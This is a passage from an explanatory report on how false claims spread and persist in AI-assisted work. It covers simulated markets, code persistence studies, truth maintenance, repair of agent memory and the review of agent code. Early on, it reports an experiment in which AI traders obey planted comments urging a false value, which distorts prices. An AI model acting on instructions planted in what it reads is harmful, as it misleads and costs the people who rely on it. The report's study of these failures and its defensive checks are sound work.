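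The researchers simulated a market with one asset for 100 rounds. They set the asset's true value at 100, raised it to 120 and later lowered it to 90, and measured how far the price was from that value. They then replaced more and more of the traders, who had been buying and selling at random, with copies of one AI model. The AI traders received a fairly accurate estimate of the true value. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

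In another test, the AI traders also read eight comments in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. When every trader was an AI, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 traded in the right direction 54 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 42 percent. With neutral comments, both always traded in the right direction.

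The experiment's design made some of this damage likely. The comments told the traders to use the lower value, so the test measured obedience to a false instruction as well as belief in a false claim. All the AI traders in a market were copies of the same model, and the researchers ran each version only three times. The setup resembles hundreds of projects loading the same skill file more than it resembles 1,000 firms asking their own questions.

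Ross and colleagues also compared seven models in 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's decisions that responded to the gap between price and value, and found that what remained was more similar among more capable models. Coming from the same company made no clear difference to how similar two models were. But the simulated markets used only three models and didn't isolate the effect of capability, so they don't show that more capable models make a market riskier.

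A simulation like this can show that shared false information is enough to make normally helpful agents harmful, but not how often real firms rely on the same false source or whether somebody would notice and stop the agents. Ross and colleagues warn that real markets have many related assets and participants who adapt.

There is a little evidence from real markets. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study that found orders for shares in "hard-to-read firms" became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. Many investors relying on the same models could explain this, but the timing alone doesn't rule out other causes.

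### When colleagues stop checking

Checking would catch some of these errors, but people may check less if they see that their colleagues don't. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who each face 100 tasks. For each task, a person can work alone, accept an AI's answer or check it, and tends to choose whatever seems most worthwhile. People who check find out whether the AI was right, while those who don't check get a vaguer and overly favourable impression of it. Biswas then adds a social effect that makes accepting answers unchecked more attractive to people who see others doing it.

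When the AI was poor and the tasks were hard, people checked 29 percent of the time with no social effect and 0.2 percent of the time with the strongest effect. If the share of the 1,000 firms that check fell by the same amount, and each check caught 90 percent of errors, the expected number of failures would rise from about 30 to 40. Checking declined smoothly as the social effect grew, so Biswas expects a real decline to be gradual and therefore hard to notice.

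Biswas also tried to reverse the decline, starting from a weaker social effect under which people checked 4 percent of the time. Cutting the effort of checking by three-quarters raised this to only 12 percent, while letting people see others check raised it to 100 percent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Biswas made seeing others check more than three times as influential as seeing others not check. When seeing others check had less influence, checking recovered only partly.

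Biswas presents the model as a way to study mechanisms, not as a forecast. The model assumes that people imitate each other, so it can't show that they do, or how strongly. A team could test this by showing the "check" entry of each claim's record in code reviews and seeing whether people check more often.

### Errors that stay while the work goes on

A team that copies nothing from others can still accumulate false claims if it adds them faster than it finds them. Suppose it adds 25 claims a month and 4 percent are false, which means one new false claim a month. If the team finds a tenth of its remaining false claims each month, their number levels off at about ten. If it finds only 2 percent, it has about 19 after two years, and the number keeps rising toward 50. The limit is:

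new false claims per month ÷ share found per month

If an assistant helps the team work twice as fast and the share it finds stays the same, the limit doubles too.

The share of false claims that real teams find is unknown, but there are figures for other faults. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* examined 302,600 commits by five AI coding tools. The researchers ran automatic code checkers on each file before and after a commit, and counted each new warning on a changed line as an issue the commit had introduced. They looked for each issue in the latest version of the project. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 22.7 percent were still there.

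| Time since the commit | Issues still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

If developers were steadily fixing these issues, older ones would be rarer. Because age makes so little difference, it seems that most repairs happen early and that the remaining issues tend to stay. But the age groups contain different commits from different projects, which could hide a real decline.

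Few of these issues resemble false claims. About 89 percent are "code smells", problems of style and maintainability such as unused variables. Another 6 percent could make a program fail, and just under 5 percent are possible security problems. One security problem does rest on a belief about the outside world. In December 2024, the coding agent Devin added a request with no time limit to an outside service, so the program could wait forever if the service didn't answer. The line was still there when the researchers checked.

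How long an error lasts probably depends partly on whether an automatic tool can detect it. In one project, a maintainer removed a harmless unused variable the next day, in a commit that mentioned an automatic checker's warning. In another, the agent used a variable it had never defined, and the error stayed for 42 days, although it would crash the program when that line ran. The credit function wouldn't trigger any such warning, because its code is valid.

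The 22.7 percent could be too low, because the researchers counted an issue as resolved if someone deleted the whole file. Their method also misjudged whether an issue had survived in about 15 percent of a sample they checked by hand. They didn't compare AI code with human code, so the figure can't show whether faults from AI last longer than those from people.

### Sound, or only undisturbed

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, January 2026, revised November) compared how long code written by AI agents and by humans lasts, whether or not it is faulty. The study followed 648,959 lines in 215 projects until the end of 2025. With every contribution given equal weight, people or agents had changed or deleted 28.0 percent of the agents' lines and 34.5 percent of the human lines by then. Within the same project, an agent's line was about 17 percent less likely than a human's to be changed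 or deleted at any given time, though there was no difference in the first two weeks. When every line was given equal weight instead, a few huge contributions dominated the results, and the difference could have been due to chance.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) then ran 88 versions of the analysis. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, hardly ever appeared to change sooner than human code. For Devin, which works with less supervision, the result depended on the method. Across projects, its lines appeared to change sooner in 15 of 22 versions when the researchers treated all lines as independent, but in only 3 when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

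Other studies reach different conclusions. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Popescu and colleagues in which human-written lines lasted longer than any agent's. Xia and Miller found that agent code lasted about as long as human code but needed more bug fixes. We can therefore be fairly confident that developers don't generally throw away agent code soon after accepting it, but not that it's better than human code.

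These findings are consistent with faults persisting, because a line that nobody touches keeps any fault it has. Rahman and colleagues warn that stable code may just be in a part of the system that rarely changes. Their own data support this. A file's size and recent changes predicted whether someone would change it again better than the words in its code did, scoring 0.78 against 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A false claim may therefore last for years in a file that people rarely change, even though correct code in a busy file may change often.

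Bug fixes made up 35.6 percent of the commits that changed agent-written lines and 32.5 percent of those that changed human-written lines. This small difference is some evidence that agent code does not contain a large number of hidden defects. But the researchers identified bug fixes by keywords in commit messages, and could count only defects found by the end of 2025.

The reassurance that age provides depends on how likely an error would have been to show itself. Let p be the chance that a claim was false when the team adopted it, and q the chance that somebody would have noticed by now if it was. If nobody has noticed a problem, the chance that it is false is now:

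p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

For a package that developers install every day, q might be 0.99, since an invented name fails at once. A 4 percent chance of error then drops to 0.04 percent. For the credit function, q might be only 0.05 after a few months, because the duplicates are hidden among ordinary balances. The chance of error is then still 3.8 percent, so those months of apparent success provide almost no evidence that the claim is correct. Logs showing that the provider had once sent a notice twice and the balance had risen only once would be stronger evidence.

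### False claims that return as sources

A false claim is harder to expose once people publish it where others look for facts. If the claim came from an assistant, it could return to an assistant's answers through search results, documentation or training data, but the evidence that this full cycle happens is weak.

The skill directories show part of the loop, since an agent can load a false command directly from one of their pages without any new model training. A developer who searches for react-codeshift may also find many pages that use it and conclude that it is real. Eriksen traced all the copies to a single commit, so they should count as one source. It is therefore more useful to check where each page got the claim than to count the pages that repeat it.

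Earlier incidents show other parts of how a wrong claim spreads. At Amazon, an assistant picked up a false claim from an outdated wiki, but there is no sign that an AI wrote the wiki. The OECD's model-written entry on the Meta incident put a false detail about OpenClaw into a public database. An assistant could now repeat that detail, but no one has shown that one has.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for AI models' influence on people's forecasts, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The site's forecasts moved toward the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but this could be because both were getting closer to the truth. Once the study allowed for that, it found no clear effect of the models. It had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users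 are skilled forecasters who may be less likely than most people to copy an AI.

The study also found that people's errors from before ChatGPT existed resembled the models' errors across five subject areas, with a correlation of 0.87. The models probably learned these biases from human writing. This is weak evidence because it covers only five subject areas, but it fits the general point that many false claims circulated before any model repeated them.

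Nobody appears to have traced a specific false claim from one assistant's answer, through a published page, into the training of a later model. The invented package, react-codeshift, would make a reasonable test. Researchers could prompt models trained before and after October 2025 for a tool to update React code, with web search turned off, and count how often each model's output includes that name. An increase would suggest that the copies had entered the training data. No increase would be harder to interpret, because the newer models' training data might also have included Eriksen's article explaining that the name was invented.

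## Noticing a false claim and correcting what was built on it

The credit company's false credits stayed hidden because nobody compared the balances with the provider's own list of payments. With 40 duplicates a month, a daily comparison would have a 74 percent chance of finding a false credit on the first day, and a 93 percent chance within two. By then, the company would typically have given away €80, compared with €7,200 after six months. This comparison works even if nobody suspects the claim. But when it reveals an error, the company still has to work out what else the error affected.

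### Building so that errors show

A claim is easier to correct if it sits in one place. If three products each have their own copy of the credit function, somebody has to find and repair all three, whereas a shared function needs only one repair. For the same reason, a tax rate belongs in one named spreadsheet cell rather than in 40 formulas.

The team can then turn the claim into an automatic check. *Design by contract*, a method that Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s, attaches such checks to each part of a program. A precondition must hold before a function starts, a postcondition must hold when it finishes, and an invariant must hold throughout. A natural postcondition for the credit function, that the balance has risen by the amount in the notice, would miss the error because it holds even when the notice is a duplicate. A useful invariant is that total credits equal total payments.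 The company needs the provider's figures to test this, because its own contain the error.

Different checks suit different claims. An assertion inside the function can stop it when a notice gives an amount in dollars instead of euros. Python skips "assert" statements in optimised mode, so a check that protects money should be an ordinary condition. A test against the provider's test environment can show whether a repeated notice changes the balance, but it can't show everything about the live service. Stripe, for example, retries a failed delivery for up to three days in live use, but only three times over a few hours in its test environment. A monitor, such as the daily comparison, covers what the tests leave out.

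Every claim also needs an owner and an expiry date. An automated test can read the project's file of claims and fail when a date has passed, perhaps after a month of warnings so it doesn't block an urgent repair. A checked claim might get a year, but an unchecked one that money depends on should get a week, because the date is there to make somebody check it.

Finally, the developer has to choose what happens when the program can't determine whether a claim holds. Suppose the credit function can't reach its list of payments already credited. It could add the credit anyway, or report an error and leave the balance alone. Reporting an error is safer, because the provider will send the notice again, whereas the company may never recover a false credit it has paid out. The safe choice depends on the action. When a program can't determine whether a claim holds, it should usually keep data rather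 than delete it, and refuse access rather than grant it.

### The duplicate check

The repaired function could look like this in Python, with simplified names for the database operations:

```python
def handle_payment_notice(notice):
    # PAY-1: the same notice may arrive more than once.
    key = (notice.type, notice.payment_id)
    with database.transaction():
        if credited.add_if_new(key):
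            balances.add(notice.customer_id, notice.amount)
        else:
            monitor.count("repeated notice")
```

The operation "add_if_new" stores the key and reports whether it was new. The database itself has to enforce that keys are unique, so that two copies arriving at the same moment can't both count as new. The transaction makes the database save the key and the new balance together or not at all. Without it, a crash between the two steps could leave a payment marked as credited when the customer has received nothing.

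The key contains the payment's identifier because the notice's own identifier isn't always enough to detect a duplicate. Stripe warns that it sometimes creates two notices for the same event, each with its own identifier, and recommends recognising these duplicates by the notice's type and the identifier of the object it concerns. It also advises against using the creation time, since different notices can share a timestamp.

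The company shouldn't delete old keys too soon. A Stripe customer can resend a notice by hand for up to 30 days, and doing so doesn't cancel the automatic retries. If the company cleared its keys every week, it would still be exposed. Keeping them permanently costs almost nothing at 20,000 short entries a month.

The counter in the last line measures how often the provider really repeats its notices. A sudden rise might mean the company's server is confirming notices too slowly.

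### The same measures in a business procedure

The accounts team can't put an assertion in its refund rules, but each measure has a counterpart.

| Measure | In the credit function | In the refund procedure |
|---|---|---|
| One place | One shared function, labelled PAY-1 | One paragraph on what a balance means, which the other rules refer to |
| Source | The provider's page on duplicates | The same page, named in the procedure with the date somebody read it |
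| Running check | A test that sends the same notice twice | A comparison of credits with the provider's list before each round of refunds |
| Owner | A named developer | The head of accounts |
| Expiry | A test that fails after a year | A review date in the team's calendar |
| Safe default | Report an error and wait for the retry | Hold refunds until any difference has an explanation |

The comparison only works if the two sets of figures come from different sources. The accounts team calculated the refunds from the balances, so the two will match even if the balances are wrong.

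British regulators already require payment firms to make comparisons of this kind. Under rules that took effect on 7 May 2026, firms must make an internal and an external comparison at least once each working day, according to The Payments Association's *UK e-money and payment institutions must comply with new safeguarding rules*. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the internal comparison tests whether the money a firm protects for its customers equals the amount it should be protecting. The external one compares the firm's records with those of others, such as its banks. If a firm calculated both internal figures from its own credits, they would agree even if both were too high, and only the external comparison would reveal the problem.

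### Withdrawing a claim

When the company learns that PAY-1 is false, it has to decide which of its other beliefs to give up. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a program for this problem, a *truth maintenance system*, which stores each conclusion with its justifications. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) summarises how it works. The system marks every statement as "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). A statement is in if at least one of its justifications is valid. A justification lists statements that have to be in, and can also list statements that have to be out, as in "refund this balance unless the customer has disputed it". Statements can't support each other in a circle.

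The credit company's beliefs can serve as an example, with three assumptions (A to C) and five conclusions (1 to 5).

| Statement | Justification | Assumptions it rests on | If the company withdraws A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The provider sends each notice once | Assumed | A | Out |
| B. The company may refund small balances after a year | Assumed | B | In |
| C. The provider's monthly statement is correct | Assumed | C | In |
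| 1. Every credit matches a separate payment | A | A | Out |
| 2. The company can pay out balances when accounts close | 1 | A | Out |
| 3. The company can refund small balances now | 1 and B | A and B | Out |
| 4. It needs €50,000 for these payments this year | 2 and 3 | A and B | Out |
| 5. Customers paid in more than €500,000 in June | 1 (from June's credits), or C (from June's statement) | A, or C | In |

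Withdrawing A removes the only justification for conclusion 1, which in turn removes the support for 2 and 3, and then for 4. Conclusion 3 is withdrawn even though B still holds, because it depends on both A and B. Conclusion 5 loses one justification but keeps the other, so nobody has to recalculate June's income to know that it was above €500,000.

De Kleer's main change was to store the third column. Doyle's system records only the immediate justifications, so it has to work through them to find what an assumption affects. De Kleer's version labels each statement with every minimal set of assumptions from which it can be derived. To withdraw A, the program ignores every set that contains A and keeps any statement that has a set left. It can also hold conclusions from conflicting assumptions at the same time, so the company could see what would follow if the provider repeated its notices,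 even before learning whether it does.

That is useful when figures disagree. Suppose June's credits add up to €601,200 but the provider's statement gives €600,000. A and C can't both be true, but the difference alone doesn't show which is false. De Kleer calls such a combination of assumptions a *nogood*. The program rules out only conclusions that need both assumptions, so it keeps conclusion 5, which needs A or C but not both.

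Withdrawing a conclusion is also different from declaring it false, as de Kleer says explicitly. When the company withdraws conclusion 2, it loses its reason to pay out the balances, but most of them are still right. After six months, only 240 of roughly 120,000 credits are false. The company should therefore hold the payments while it checks, rather than cancel them.

### Where the method works and where it doesn't

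Language models don't reliably work out on their own what should change when a claim is withdrawn. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After a model answered, the researchers withdrew the statement about priority and asked again. The models were right 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7 percent of the time when it should have stayed the same because the original candidate also had the highest score. Letting the models write a brief explanation first raised the second figure to 74.5 percent. An instruction to consider the remaining evidence improved five of the models by 8.6 points on average.

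These models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the best current ones would probably do better. Still, someone who tells an assistant that PAY-1 is false and asks it to correct the company's documents should also check that it hasn't deleted statements that are still true, such as the one about June's income.

Having a program do the withdrawing is more dependable, but the program needs a record of what depends on what. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for agents with long-term memory. In the paper's simulated conversations, an agent checks that a software library is safe to publish and remembers the result. Many sessions later, it receives a message saying that somebody has revoked a security key. The library depends on that key through another component, but the message names only the key.

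With an ordinary memory that stored facts separately, the agent published 62 percent of the objects that were unsafe because of a failure elsewhere in the chain. The researchers' tool, Tether, records what each result depends on when the agent stores it, and stops presenting the result as a pass once any of those dependencies has failed. Tether cut the share of these unsafe objects that were published to 0.3 percent, with 37 percent fewer checks than verifying everything. Discarding all stored results after any failure was just as safe but needed 32 percent more checks than Tether.

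Tether did much worse when the dependencies were stated in a different session from the results. The agent then published between 9.4 and 22.1 percent of those unsafe objects. This is a good reason to write down a dependency on the day somebody creates it, as with the April entry in PAY-1.

Other projects have the same weakness. *PACMI* (2026) applies truth maintenance to an agent's written memories, but in its tests the links between memories came from annotations, and finding them automatically is left to future work. *MemTX* (2026) states that it never repairs a conclusion whose origin nobody recorded. Most companies have even less information about where their conclusions came from, because many of their decisions are based on something a colleague said in a meeting.

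The other difficulty is that some actions based on a false claim can't be undone. When *MemTX* withdraws a claim, it revokes beliefs, sets summaries aside until it can rebuild them, and schedules a compensating step for reversible actions. It can only log irreversible ones. In its example, an agent has issued a refund because of a false belief about who was eligible, and the system marks the refund as an effect that has escaped. A refund can also be reversible until the bank settles it, but *MemTX* doesn't model that change.

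A truth maintenance system can also restore a conclusion if the assumption turns out to be right after all. A company that has wrongly asked customers for money can apologise, but it can't undo having asked.

### What to do after a discovery

The order of repairs matters. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an order for repairing agents' memories. The system first withdraws everything derived from the false source, then rebuilds it from what is still valid, and makes each item available again only after validating it and everything it depends on. Agents were exposed to between 69.8 and 94.3 percent of the invalid memories without such a procedure and to none with it, provided that the record of dependencies was complete.

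A company can follow much the same order. The credit company, having discovered the error in July, would do the following:

1. Stop further use. The accounts team suspends payouts the same day. The developer has the server store incoming notices without crediting them, which is safer than switching off the address that receives them. If Stripe finds an address disabled when it retries a notice, it stops retrying that notice.
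2. Find what depends on the claim, and any copies. The developer searches for PAY-1 and for every other function that handles payment notices. A text search can't find a missing check, so somebody has to read each function. The assistant's other answers about the provider need checking too.
3. Correct the code, then the data. The developer installs the duplicate check and fills its list with all past payments before turning crediting back on. With an empty list, a late copy of an old notice would still count as new. The accounts team then compares each balance with the provider's list and enters every correction as a separate transaction, so that the history stays visible.
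4. Tell the people affected. These include the accounts team, customers whose balances will change, and whoever audits the company.
5. Correct the source. If the assistant drew on an internal page, as in the Amazon incident, somebody has to update that page. Here it answered from its training, which the company can't change. The company can put the right answer in the instruction file that its agents load, and report the error to the assistant's developer.

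In *AssumptionMiner*'s tests, changing one assumption sometimes broke lines linked to another, so letting an assistant rewrite the function without testing the code around it would be risky.

If customers have spent or withdrawn half of the false credit, the company is missing €3,600, in about 120 amounts of €30. Ten minutes of staff time costs €15, so a repayment request that takes 20 minutes costs the full €30 it could recover. It may be better to write off the missing money and explain the corrections to customers who still have false credit.

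### Whether another approval helps

After an incident, companies often require one more person to approve each change, as Amazon reportedly did for its critical systems. Research on whether this works is mostly indirect, and none of the studies below counted false claims.

A mistake at Citigroup shows how approval can fail. In April 2024, the bank meant to send a customer $280 but credited the account with $81 trillion, according to *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025), which cites the *Financial Times*. A payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later. Citi didn't confirm the amount, and said other controls would have stopped any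 money from leaving the bank.

No AI was involved, but two people approved an obvious error that a check of the balances then revealed. The case doesn't show how often approvals work, because entries that approvers stop rarely make the news.

*Streamlining change approval*, from Google's DORA research programme, gives broader evidence from 2019 that formal approval by people outside a team is not associated with fewer failed changes. Such approval slowed teams down, so they released larger batches of changes less often, which was associated with more failures. DORA recommends review by a close colleague, supported by automated tests and monitoring. But the research relies on surveys, and teams with frequent failures may be more likely to introduce formal approval. The research also predates coding agents.

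Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over about seven months of 2025, each of whom reviewed at least ten contributions by coding agents to public projects. They approved 27.9 percent of the contributions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human contributions in the same projects fell between January and June, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient with everyone.

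Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. The agents improved during 2025, so their work may have deserved more approvals. The drop in comments fits either explanation, because a reviewer has less to say about code that needs no changes.

Reviewers have more to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects and found that regular contributors typically submitted nearly three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. By June 2026, the rate of human comments had dropped to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for contributions with signs of AI use and to 46 percent for the rest. These figures suggest that reviewers write roughly as many comments as before but spread them over much more code.

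Lighter review doesn't necessarily let more defects through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had ordered its developers to double their output. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of submitting an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they were probably just busier. The study calls this result suggestive because it couldn't link fixes to particular changes. It also looked only two weeks ahead, which is too short to catch an error like the credit company's.

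Meta has removed human review from some code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that selects low-risk changes, has a model review them, and releases those that pass. It has released more than 331,000 changes. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common.

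Much of that difference comes from the selection. In the researchers' example, a risk score flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would cause incidents more than 13 times as often as the rest, no matter who reviewed them. The results still support letting people concentrate on risky changes, but Meta trained the score mainly to predict production incidents, so it may be poor at spotting errors that never set off an alarm.

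An extra approver at the credit company would probably have approved the function, as the first reviewer did. The company would gain more by requiring that approver to open the provider's documentation or see the result of a test that sends the same notice twice. Either check takes about ten minutes, and only changes that can pay out money need it.
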